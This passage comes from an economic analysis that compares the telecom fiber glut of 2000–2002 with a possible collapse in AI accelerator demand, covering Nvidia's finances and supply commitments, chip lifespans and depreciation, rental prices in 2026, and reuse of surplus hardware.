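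The price collapse also lowered what it would have cost to carry video. Odlyzko estimated that the average American watched about three hours of television a day, which at 1 megabit per second averages 125 kilobits per second over the whole day. On a fully used circuit from New York to Los Angeles, that would have cost about $120 a month per viewer at the 2000 price and $10 at the 2002 price. Both figures are too low, because people watch at the same hours and a carrier must have enough capacity for the peak.

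But prices would eventually have fallen without a glut. Odlyzko, in *Threats to the Internet*, estimated that transmission costs were falling about 33 percent a year around 2008. At that pace, a circuit that cost $1.8 million in 2000 would have reached $150,000 in about 2006. At 16 percent a year, the rate at which long-haul equipment prices fell in the last years of the boom, it would have taken until 2014. The surplus may therefore have brought cheap long-distance capacity forward by four years to more than a decade. Neither rate is a reliable baseline, because carriers' prices in 2000 included profits that competition would have reduced anyway, and leftover capacity may have contributed to the later 33 percent decline.

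Growth in internet traffic slowed even as the price of long-distance capacity collapsed. RHK estimated that American traffic growth fell from 100 percent in 2001 to 85 percent in 2002, and by 2008 Odlyzko put it at 50 to 60 percent. The slowdown suggests that something other than price was the main limit on demand, although some of the effect of lower prices could have come later, since new services take years to develop.

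Connections to homes and offices are the most likely candidate. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that carrying a broadband customer's traffic across the backbone cost about $3 a month, and that most of the cost of internet service was at the edges of the network. In 2004, a broker estimated in Wired that the last stretch to the customer could cost twice as much as the long-distance part. A business line that had cost $1,000 to $2,000 a month in 2000 still cost $650 to $700, a much smaller drop than on long-distance routes.

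Slow home connections were a particular problem for cloud storage. Odlyzko noted in 2008 that American homes typically uploaded at 0.3 megabits per second, so copying a 300-gigabyte disk to a data center would take three months. Internet traffic per person in Hong Kong and South Korea was then about six times the American level, despite the American surplus of long-distance fiber. Hong Kong had much faster home connections than the United States. The comparison is imperfect because Hong Kong and South Korea are compact, and traffic growth in Hong Kong had already slowed sharply by then despite its fast connections.

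Video companies also found ways to use less long-distance capacity. Levy describes how Google put racks of servers close to its users and stored popular YouTube videos on them, so most viewers received a video from a few miles away. The network then had to carry each popular video across the country only a few times, however many people watched it.

The claim is more convincing for the networks between data centers, where Google used leftover fiber and home connections did not matter. For streaming to homes, the surplus probably lowered costs and brought some services forward, but faster local connections and nearby servers were at least as important. Internet providers passed on some of the savings. Beckert credited cheap long-distance capacity with helping bring the price of home broadband to within a few dollars of dial-up.

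### Who bore the losses

Shareholders and lenders paid for most of this. IEEE ComSoc puts the loss of stock market wealth at $2 trillion, but much of that was boom-time share value that nobody had spent on a network. Odlyzko estimated that construction wasted a tenth as much, $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. His statement appeared in The Economist and is quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). His estimate is also uncertain, because Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, reported that companies had spent about $90 billion on American fiber networks in five years. The two figures must cover different kinds of spending.

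Investors in carriers with sensible demand forecasts lost money too. While consulting on lawsuits after the crash, Odlyzko learned that Global Crossing had planned its first transatlantic cable assuming that demand would double each year, which was about right. The company had also assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but they did not, and the price of its capacity collapsed along with everyone else's.

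Many workers lost their jobs. Corning alone idled fiber plants and laid off 12,000 people. Part of what investors lost went to customers, through lower prices, and to the companies that bought networks cheaply. The money spent on fiber that was never lit was wasted, because it paid for labor and materials that produced nothing anyone used.

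## Whether AI hardware progress would stall after a collapse in demand

Buyers of AI accelerators, the chips used mainly to train and run AI models, are now building about as fast as carriers were in 2000. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93 percent of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). JDS Uniphase depended slightly less on telecom in its boom year than Nvidia now does on data centers.

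If AI orders collapsed as optical orders did, Nvidia could probably afford to keep its research going, though that depends on whether it could get out of the huge purchases it has promised its suppliers. Its smaller rivals might not be able to keep funding their research.

### Whether a bust is coming

AI share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent on November 5 and closed about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). The main index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its level a month earlier.

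Nvidia's sales had not fallen. On November 17 it forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, up 12 percent from the last, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. But the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the forecast implies that revenue per week will grow only 4 percent, after growing 20 percent last quarter. Nvidia may just be cautious, since its previous forecast was about 7 percent too low. If this one is too low by the same percentage, revenue per week will grow 12 percent.

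Share prices gave early warning in the telecom bust. JDS Uniphase's market value, for example, peaked months before its sales did. But shares also fall for many other reasons, so the autumn's fall in share prices is weak evidence about orders.

One of the two main arguments for doubting that AI will repeat the telecom bust is that AI chips are in use, whereas most of the fiber laid in the boom was unused. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a version of this argument in the company's August results, saying that AI was doing useful work and that "compute is revenue" (Nvidia (2026)). He added that one laboratory had driven the buildout a year earlier, and that several were now expanding.

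Even if AI chips are busy, demand for new ones could still fall. A working chip should be compared with lit capacity, not dark fiber, and TeleChoice found that lit capacity was also busy while component orders were collapsing. High use shows that buyers needed the chips they have already installed, but it is weak evidence of how many more they will need next year or whether users are paying enough to cover the cost.

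The other argument is that the buyers are much richer than the carriers were. This is true of the largest cloud companies, which had very profitable businesses before the AI boom, but their spending is reaching the limit of what those businesses can pay for. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports an estimate from June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would have to pay for any further growth in spending with borrowing or savings. Many carriers had to stop buying when lenders refused them. A refusal could stop the cloud companies' spending from growing, but it would not force them to stop buying.

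Customers other than the largest cloud companies are a growing part of the market. In the July quarter, Nvidia's sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other enterprises grew 138 percent from a year earlier and made up 45 percent of its data center revenue. Sales to the largest cloud companies grew 102 percent. Some of the other customers are surely rich too, but the smaller cloud companies look more like the new carriers of the 1990s.

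The Bank of England is worried about AI borrowing. According to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with the $200 billion behind the long-distance networks of the telecom boom. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect, but it did not predict a collapse in orders.

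### Orders

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Growth this fast makes orders very sensitive to forecasts. If sales of computing capacity grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the last 12 months. Buyers who expect their need to keep growing at that pace must add one and a half times their existing capacity in the coming year. The table shows what happens if their need grows more slowly, assuming the price of a unit of computing also falls by 30 percent that year.

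| Growth in computing needed | Computing bought, compared with last year | Compared with what suppliers planned for | Suppliers' revenue, compared with last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | +150% | As planned | +75% |
| 60% | No change | −60% | −30% |
| 50% | −17% | −67% | −42% |
| 29% | −51% | −81% | −66% |

So revenue could fall as far as JDS Uniphase's did in fiscal 2002 even if the world needed 29 percent more computing than the year before. The 30 percent price cut is only an assumption, and the table leaves out replacements. Chips go out of date much faster than fiber, so their owners would have to replace some of them, and those orders would make the drop in revenue smaller.

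Stockpiles made the optical slump worse, and AI shows some signs of a similar buildup. Nvidia's inventory grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. Its commitments to buy from suppliers then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If that increase happened in one quarter, commitments grew about twice as fast as revenue. These commitments may be more sensible than the system vendors' double ordering in 2000. They may, for example, be long contracts for scarce parts, but those parts would be just as hard to use up if demand fell.

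Nvidia also has trouble knowing who its final customers are. In its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the first half of its fiscal year. Direct customers include distributors and the manufacturers that assemble servers, so these three may not use the chips themselves, and Nvidia has to estimate its sales to the companies that do. It believes that one unnamed AI research company accounts for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing from cloud companies that bought the chips. Nvidia is therefore two steps from this user's demand, as JDS Uniphase was from internet traffic.

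Investors are suing Nvidia over statements it made in 2017 and 2018 about distributors' unsold stock and about how much of the demand for its graphics chips came from cryptocurrency miners. The court has not decided whether Nvidia misled anyone. A count of accelerators that customers have bought but not yet switched on would be the best evidence of whether they are ordering more AI hardware than they need.

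### Nvidia's research budget after a 66 percent fall in sales

In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on R&D, or 7.3 percent of its $96.2 billion revenue. If revenue fell by 66 percent, to $32.7 billion, maintaining that R&D spending would take 21.6 percent of revenue. JDS Uniphase would have needed to spend 30 percent of its reduced revenue to maintain its own R&D spending.

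Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75 percent in the July quarter. R&D and overhead together cost $8.4 billion, so after the fall in revenue Nvidia would need a gross margin of only about 26 percent to pay for both. It also had $56.6 billion in cash and bonds it could easily sell.

| What happens to prices | Gross margin | Profit or loss after R&D and overhead, per quarter | How long $56.6 billion would cover the gap |
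|---|---|---|---|
| They hold, and Nvidia sells 66% fewer chips | 75% | $16.1 billion profit | No gap |
| They halve, and it sells 32% fewer | 50% | $7.9 billion profit | No gap |
| They fall 66%, and it sells as many as before | 26% | $0.2 billion profit | No gap |
| Nvidia sells at cost | 0% | $8.4 billion loss | 20 months |
| Margin falls to JDS Uniphase's in fiscal 2002 | −7% | $10.6 billion loss | 16 months |

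In the first three rows, the cost of making each chip stays the same. All five rows exclude tax, dividends and interest. Using the October results would improve the figures slightly, because revenue grew faster than operating expenses.

Nvidia is safer than JDS Uniphase was, mainly because of its margins rather than its savings. JDS Uniphase entered fiscal 2002 with enough cash and short-term investments to pay for five and a half years of research at the previous year's rate. Nvidia has enough for two years, and it raised almost $25 billion of that by selling bonds in June 2026.

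JDS Uniphase had cash but still cut its research by more than half within two years. Even a company that can fund research has to believe that someone will buy the result. Nvidia would also face pressure from shareholders. It paid them $45 billion in buybacks and dividends in the first half of its fiscal year, more than three times what it spent on R&D. It could suspend the buybacks at any time and free far more money than its research needs. Whether it would do that before cutting research can't be determined from its accounts and is a matter of judgment.

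Nvidia's research might also fall by less than its research spending. Its spending on computing for R&D more than doubled in the year to July, while pay for researchers and other R&D staff rose 30 percent. Computing would be cheap after a bust, so Nvidia could run the same simulations and tests for less, a saving that JDS Uniphase's researchers did not have.

Smaller chip designers would have a harder time. One that spends a quarter of its revenue on R&D would have to spend 74 percent to keep its R&D budget constant after the same fall, and few companies earn a gross margin that high. Progress might then depend heavily on Nvidia and on companies such as Google that design their own accelerators and can pay for them from other businesses. Intel similarly paid for silicon photonics from processor sales.

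### Commitments to suppliers and customers

The budget scenario leaves out Nvidia's largest risk, which is that it has promised to buy parts for chips it might not be able to sell. At the October quarter's rate of production, $390 billion of parts would cover a little over 13 quarters of manufacturing. If Nvidia made only a third as many chips, it would use about $133 billion of parts over that time and have about $257 billion of parts left over.

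If prices held, Nvidia's profit after R&D and overhead would be around $270 billion over the same period, and paying for all the surplus parts would take nearly all of it. If prices fell too, Nvidia would lose money and would have to cut research or borrow to pay for it.

This is close to a worst case, because suppliers often agree to delay deliveries or change an order rather than bankrupt a customer, and some of the parts would fit later products. But Nvidia warns investors that it may be unable to reduce these commitments if demand changes. It already had this problem on a smaller scale in early 2025, when it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations for the H20, a chip it had designed for China. We could better predict its research budget in a bust from the terms on which it could cancel these commitments than from its cash balance.

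Nvidia also supports its customers in ways that recall the vendor financing of Lucent and Nortel. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The July report describes several kinds of support:

- Nvidia guarantees up to $108.5 billion of customers' payments if they default. Almost all of this, $105 billion, is for a data center campus in Ohio that an affiliate of OpenAI will lease. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia hardware.
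- It has agreed to buy up to about $36 billion of computing capacity from AI cloud companies if they cannot sell it to anyone else.
- Some large customers have longer to pay. In July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, more than it held in cash and bonds.
- It owned about $94 billion of shares in other companies, many of them presumably in AI.

In a bust, a struggling cloud company could stop ordering Nvidia's chips, pay late and leave Nvidia with its unsold capacity, while Nvidia's shares in the company lost value. Lucent and Nortel had the same problem in the telecom bust.

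The timing of the guarantees helps Nvidia, though, because each one takes effect only when its part of the Ohio site is finished and the lease begins. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. It would owe little or nothing if the bust came before then and construction stopped, but it could owe a lot if the bust came in 2030. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests that the landlord does not yet regard OpenAI as one of the rich buyers.

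### Start-ups

A chip start-up is about as vulnerable to a collapse in demand as an optical start-up was. It has to pay its engineers for years before it has a product to sell, so it depends on investors to keep funding it. Those investors would have no more reason to be patient than they did when telecom venture funding collapsed, and many would also have lost money on other AI companies.

Nvidia can buy start-ups with cash, whereas JDS Uniphase could no longer buy them with its shares once the share price had collapsed. In the first half of its fiscal year, Nvidia paid $2.9 billion in connection with Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running AI models, and it now sells an accelerator under the Groq name. If it stayed profitable through a bust, it could buy promising designs cheaply, provided it did not have to pay the money to its suppliers first.

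That would preserve some of the technology, but not necessarily the competition. A large company can also shut down a good idea when it decides the market has gone, as Corning did with its wavelength switches. The best evidence on whether a start-up would survive is whether it already has paying customers and how many months of spending its cash would cover. Customers and cash probably helped to save Agility's tunable lasers.

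### Skilled staff and factories

Nvidia pays its engineers partly in shares, which made up 22 percent of its R&D expense in the July quarter. The shares it granted in the first half of the year were worth an average of $184 each when granted. If the price fell by two-thirds, the shares an engineer was still waiting to receive would be worth about $62 each, and a competitor could much more easily make a better offer. Replacing the lost value in cash would cost Nvidia about $1 billion a quarter, which it could afford only in the first two rows of the scenario.

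Engineers who left AI hardware would probably stay closer to their old work than the inventors who gave up photonic integration did. A chip designer can move to a company that makes processors for phones, cars or computers and use much the same skills. Cloud companies that design their own accelerators would also hire some of them, unless those companies were cutting back too.

Optical component firms ran their own production lines, whereas Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, so it has no factories to move abroad if demand collapses. The people with the manufacturing knowledge work for the chip manufacturers, memory makers and packaging companies that supply it.

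Suppliers of chip packaging, testing and circuit boards are expanding for AI. Nvidia has announced plans to increase capacity with Amkor, Ibiden, Unimicron and several others, according to TechPowerUp. If orders collapsed, these suppliers might close the new lines and lay off the people who had learned to run them, as optical suppliers did before their capacity shortage of 2006. The damage would depend on whether lines built for AI chips could make other products in the meantime.

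### Help from other industries

Coherent receivers arrived after the bust partly because computer chips had kept improving. AI accelerators also depend on general progress in chipmaking, and buyers of phones and computers would go on paying for some of it. But the chip industry in 2001 was far larger than the optical component industry, so losing optical orders barely affected it. The AI industry is not small relative to the chip industry. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments is about 25 times the highest estimate of the whole optical component market in 2000. A collapse in Nvidia's orders could reduce the money available for the next generation of manufacturing processes and memory, and so slow progress in chips for every other purpose too.

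The biggest reason to expect a worse outcome than the optical industry's seems to be that AI may pay for much of the research its hardware depends on. We could check this fairly easily by looking at AI's share of revenue at the leading chip and memory manufacturers, and of orders for the machines they use. If AI pays for a small part of these companies' research, accelerators would keep improving at little expense to the AI industry, much as optical receivers did, but they would not if AI pays for half.

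A collapse in AI demand would also hurt makers of optical components again. AI data centers need large numbers of optical links to connect their chips. Nvidia's newest switches can use either plug-in transceivers or co-packaged optics, in which the optical parts sit right next to the switch chip, and Nvidia is planning a new type of optical module with Cisco for AI networks. The optical industry, which once depended on carriers, now has a second set of customers making equally ambitious forecasts. Its suppliers are again several steps from the final user, so the process that wiped out their orders in 2001 would apply again, though they would still have carriers as customers.

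### If only frontier training stopped

The analysis above applies if orders of every kind collapse. Companies might instead stop training new frontier models, because a government required it or because larger models no longer seemed worth the cost, while people kept using existing models. Running models for users, called inference, also requires accelerators.

Suppose half of all accelerators are used for training and half for inference, though the true split is uncertain. If training stopped, its chips could switch to inference, and inference capacity would double at once. Cloud companies would then need no new chips until inference demand had doubled. That would take nine months if demand grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 20 months if it grew by 50 percent a year.

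A halt to training could therefore cause a sudden drop in orders even if people used AI as much as before. The drop would resemble the one during the 18 to 24 months when manufacturers built long-haul equipment from leftover parts. It would be smaller if some training chips were too expensive to run or in the wrong place to serve users.

After a collapse in demand, research would probably continue in a different direction. Buyers would want chips that process more queries for the same money and electricity, rather than ever larger clusters. Nvidia already sells the Groq accelerator for this purpose. Optical firms made a similar shift after 2001, from faster components to cheaper ones, but the data rate per wavelength kept rising.

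Many improvements made for inference would also help training, since both need fast memory and efficient arithmetic. The links between chips might improve more slowly, because training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results constantly, while inference usually needs far fewer. Training hardware would therefore still improve during a halt to frontier training, and if training resumed five years later, it could well start with better and cheaper chips than before the halt.

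This depends on people wanting ever more inference from models that are no longer improving much. Companies have released new models so often that nobody has had much chance to test whether they would. The best available evidence would be how quickly use of an older model grows when its price falls and nothing better replaces it.

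## Whether idle AI hardware would be useful later

Some of the fiber that carriers left dark in 2001 was still usable more than a decade later. Idle AI chips would not stay useful as long, because they wear out and newer chips do the same work at lower cost and with less electricity. An AI data center's building, power equipment and grid connection would last.

### What corresponds to fiber

An AI chip corresponds to the equipment at the ends of a fiber, not to the fiber. A data center owner can replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt and keep the building and its electricity supply, much as a carrier could upgrade the equipment on a route and keep the fiber.

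| Part of an AI data center | Closest counterpart in telecom | Service life | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and other computing equipment | WDM systems and transceivers | Disputed, from one year to six or more | About two-thirds |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | Cable and ducts | Roughly 15 to 40 years | About one-third |
| Grid connection | Rights of way | No fixed limit | Small, but it can take years to get |

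Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's newsletter, puts the price of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at $40,000 in late 2025. If each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, one megawatt supplies 500 chips, which cost $20 million. A building with its power and cooling equipment might cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, so the chips would make up roughly 57 to 67 percent of the combined cost.

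Most of the money for an AI data center goes into the part that ages fastest, which is not true of a fiber route. A dollar wasted on AI would therefore probably leave less that is useful later than a dollar wasted on fiber.

Data centers are also harder to adapt to new equipment than optical fiber. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* points out that air-cooled data centers need a complete refit before they can house liquid-cooled Blackwell systems. A data center built in 2026 might in turn need a refit for the chips of 2031.

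Still, electricity is so hard to get that some new chips are already idle. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Amazon had $5 billion of servers waiting for power. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) names them after dark fiber, but these servers are equipment without a site, whereas dark fiber was a finished route without equipment. If the servers have a useful life of six years, they lose about $830 million of their value each year they stay in a warehouse.

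BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that grid limits are delaying new connections in the United States and Europe, so developers are planning their own gas-fired plants. Many are meant to be temporary, but BloombergNEF expects it may pay to keep running them long after the grid connection arrives. A bust could therefore leave behind power plants as well as buildings.

Power might not be the main limit when investment returned, though. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) says that the main limit on AI computing was data center space in 2025, chip production in early 2026, and financing by the middle of the year.

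### How many chips would survive

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, about the rate at which sales of computing capacity have grown since 2024, and then all purchases stop. If every chip works for exactly L years, the share of the stock still working t years later is

(1 − 2.5^−(L−t)) / (1 − 2.5^−L).

| Years after purchases stop | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years | Chips last 8 years |
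|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| 4 | None | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | None | 60% | 94% |
| 6 | None | None | 84% |

When purchases stop, 60 percent of the chips are less than a year old. If each chip lasts six years, 84 percent of the total still work four years later, but the chips bought in the final year all fail in the sixth year after purchases stop.

Real chips would fail more gradually. If another 5 percent broke down each year and nobody repaired them, 69 percent would still work after four years and 47 percent after five. The best public data on breakdowns come from Meta, which tracked 24,000 A100 chips, a 2020 design, for 11 months. According to *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous summary of the evidence, individual chips rarely failed, although a cluster of that size had failures daily. Eleven months is too short to establish how long chips last.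 The same summary cites a claim that 15 percent of installed Blackwell chips had to go back to the manufacturer. Those were mostly early faults, which testing can catch, so they reveal little about how long the other chips will last.

### The dispute over useful life

Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. A $40,000 chip costs $8,000 a year on a five-year schedule and $20,000 on a two-year one. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University said in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that whether the boom is a bubble depends partly on how long the investments last.

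Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating profits by stretching their depreciation schedules. DSHR's Blog (2025) makes a similar argument, citing Bitcoin miners who raised their reported profits by depreciating their machines over five years. Nvidia now releases a new AI chip every year, which makes older ones look worse sooner. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, though its author invited corrections.

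SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that AI chips will have long lives, as ordinary server processors did. Amazon extended the depreciation schedule for its servers from three years to four in 2020. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* explains that its author worried less about short chip lives after critics pointed out that a chip too old for training the newest models can still run finished models for users.

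Epoch AI measured how long chips stay in use for frontier training, which it defines as training one of the ten largest models at the time of publication. For five designs released since 2017, the median time from the chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. A company that buys a chip two years after its release would get about two years of frontier training from it. These figures come from a boom, when laboratories could keep buying better chips. In a slump, they might train on old chips for longer.

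The accounting dispute matters a great deal to shareholders but has less bearing on whether the chips are useful. A company can still run a chip it has written off, just as JDS Uniphase went on using equipment it had written off. The owner has already paid for the chip, so it is worth running if it earns more than it costs to run.

### When running an old chip stops making sense

An owner should replace an old chip when its electricity and upkeep cost more than buying and running a new chip to do the same work. Published figures allow a rough estimate of when that would happen.

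Nishball and colleagues give an example in which Nvidia guarantees a smaller cloud company an average rent of $2.36 an hour over six years for a GB300, a newer Blackwell chip. At that rent the cloud company would break even or lose a little, so $2.36 an hour is roughly the full cost of owning and running a new chip.

Temple 8 reports that a B200 produces about 12,305 tokens (pieces of text) per second and an H100, a 2022 design, about 3,000. If the GB300 is no faster than the B200, it can do an H100's work for 58 cents an hour. An H100 draws 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. At the higher figure, its electricity costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table also includes assumed upkeep of 16 cents for the H100 and 25 cents for the GB300, and is based on an assumed total draw of 2 kilowatts for the GB300.

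| Chip and running cost per hour | Years until replacing it is cheaper, if new chips' cost per unit of work falls 30% a year | The same, if it falls 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, electricity only, 14 cents | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| H100, with upkeep, 30 cents | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| GB300, electricity only, 20 cents | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| GB300, with upkeep, 45 cents | 4.6 | 10.2 |

A chip bought just before a bust might therefore be worth running for four or five more years, and an H100 for about two. These periods depend heavily on upkeep costs (repairs, staff and space), and cheap electricity would lengthen them.

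At the slower rate of progress, every figure more than doubles. If a bust stalled progress in AI hardware, the leftover chips would stay competitive until they broke. If the hardware kept improving, the leftover chips would become obsolete sooner, but buyers would have better ones. A long stall is therefore unlikely to leave a worthless surplus. Fiber was different because better equipment raised the capacity of the fiber already installed.

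Owners replace chips earlier when electricity is scarce. Goedecke, a software engineer, gives the example of a Blackwell chip that uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A company that cannot get more electricity should use all its electricity to run the newer chips. After a bust there would be spare electricity and little cash, so Goedecke expects struggling providers to keep running models on A100s as long as that is profitable.

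### Rents in 2026

Old chips currently earn far more than they cost to run. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, H100s, released four years earlier, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals and had a median advertised price of $3.53. The lower figure is nine times the running cost assumed above.

H100 rents have both fallen and risen as the chips have aged. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. Rents fell to about $1.70 by October 2025, a decline of a little over 20 percent a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that they then rose almost 40 percent in five months because demand for computing exceeded supply.

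In September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). By Temple 8's speeds, a B200 could do an hour of H100 work for $1.65, about half of what H100 renters were paying. Those renters probably could not get newer chips. The speeds may also overstate the B200's advantage, because they rely on a compact number format that the H100 does not support. Either way, much of the H100's value in 2026 came from a shortage that a bust would end.

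Rents began to fall in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes several signs:

- SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.
- Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate.
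- The rental index firm Ornn recorded falls of 24 percent for the B300 since mid-October, and of 16 percent for the H200 and 9 percent for the B200 since early November.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that other sellers had unsold Nvidia servers. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that start-ups were trying to rent out capacity they had overcommitted to. But B200 rental prices were still 48 percent higher than in late August. This looks like the end of an extreme shortage, which could be the start of a glut or just a return to ordinary prices.

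Rents for older chips may give the first warning of a glut, but their record as a signal is poor so far. In 高 (2026), *AI周期走到“加时赛”，值得关注的四个资本开支泡沫预警信号*, a Chinese business report, Jing Sima of BCA Research argued that small customers cut their budgets first while large ones wait for new chip models. Sima saw some weakness in older chips in July, but rents for the H100, an older chip, rose 22 percent in the month to early September. In November, rents fell furthest for the newest chip in Ornn's figures.

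A glut could still idle the oldest chips first. The investor Tunguz found that when the supply of B200s surged in November 2025, renting one cost only 28 cents an hour more than renting an H200. With so small a difference, few customers would choose the older chip unless their software required it.

### Who could buy the surplus

Lenders would own many of the chips after a bust, because loans often cover 70 to 80 percent of a cluster's price. Lenders would have trouble valuing these chips. Nishball and colleagues write that no active market provides a good reference for what a used AI chip will be worth, so most lenders insist on a five-year contract with a rich customer.

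A resale business for used chips exists. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Carmen Li, who founded the price-data firm Silicon Data, describes selling certified refurbished chips. Sellers must first erase customers' data, and must follow export controls if the buyer is abroad. The Compute Law Blog notes that Morgan Stanley paid $155 million in fines and settlements after mishandling the retirement of old equipment. Export rules would probably keep many surplus chips away from Chinese companies, which might otherwise be among the most eager buyers.

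The cloud companies with the most cash could buy whole sites from bankrupt owners, as Google did with fiber. Universities and small companies would more likely rent. With $1 million, a university can rent about 42 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour. At 30 cents an hour, it could rent 380 and run experiments that only large companies can afford today. It could also run slow jobs that aren't worth the current price, such as scanning whole archives of scientific papers.

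Idle AI hardware may not attract customers even at low prices. Fierce Network reported in 2025 that Chinese data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their AI computing capacity, and that China had set up a national service to sell the rest. Yet Chinese AI companies rented advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia until new American rules blocked them in November 2026. The idle capacity was presumably too slow, too scattered or too hard to program for what they wanted.

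### Large training runs on leftover chips

Training a large model requires many chips to work in sync. Usually, each group of chips processes different examples, and all the groups average their results before the next training step. If the groups were at separate sites, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, would require every site to send about 2 terabytes per step. That would take 20 seconds over an 800-gigabit-per-second link, which could be longer than the step itself.

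Researchers have trained smaller models across distant sites by averaging only once every few hundred steps. If the sites in this example averaged once every 500 steps, the delay would shrink to 0.04 seconds per step. It is less certain that the largest models would learn as well this way. When old and new chips are mixed, the fast ones also have to wait for the slow ones unless engineers give the fast ones more work.

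Many leftover chips would already be grouped together. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up, for example, form one cluster. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 percent efficiency the cluster could do 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is roughly eight times common estimates for training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The cluster would stay useful for training only while somebody kept it together, and a creditor might get more money by selling it in pieces.

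### Better algorithms

More efficient software can increase the output of old chips, somewhat as new end equipment increased the capacity of old fiber. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, the 84 percent of chips still working after four years could produce about 13 times as much as the whole stock did before the bust.

Better algorithms would make old chips more useful, but they would often help new chips more, because designers will build future models for the memory and number formats of future chips. Old chips would therefore not necessarily become cheaper to run than new ones.

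Efficiency also reduces the number of chips people need for their current work, so it would prolong a surplus unless they found more uses for the chips. Recent evidence suggests that they do. B200 rents rose 48 percent after late August even though Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent, according to Parekh. But this evidence covers three months of a boom, and customers might respond much less to a price cut in a slump.

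### How long an AI surplus would last

Alderson makes the best-known case that a surplus of AI hardware would disappear faster than the fiber glut, because installed chips do not gain capacity the way installed fiber did. Alderson expects overbuilding to cause two or three years of financial pain before demand absorbs the extra capacity.

Alderson gets some of the numbers behind this argument wrong. In the decade after the boom, the commercial capacity of a fiber grew about tenfold, not 100,000-fold, and traffic grew by 48 to 60 percent a year, depending on the estimate, rather than linearly. The argument still holds, because even a tenfold gain made the glut last much longer.

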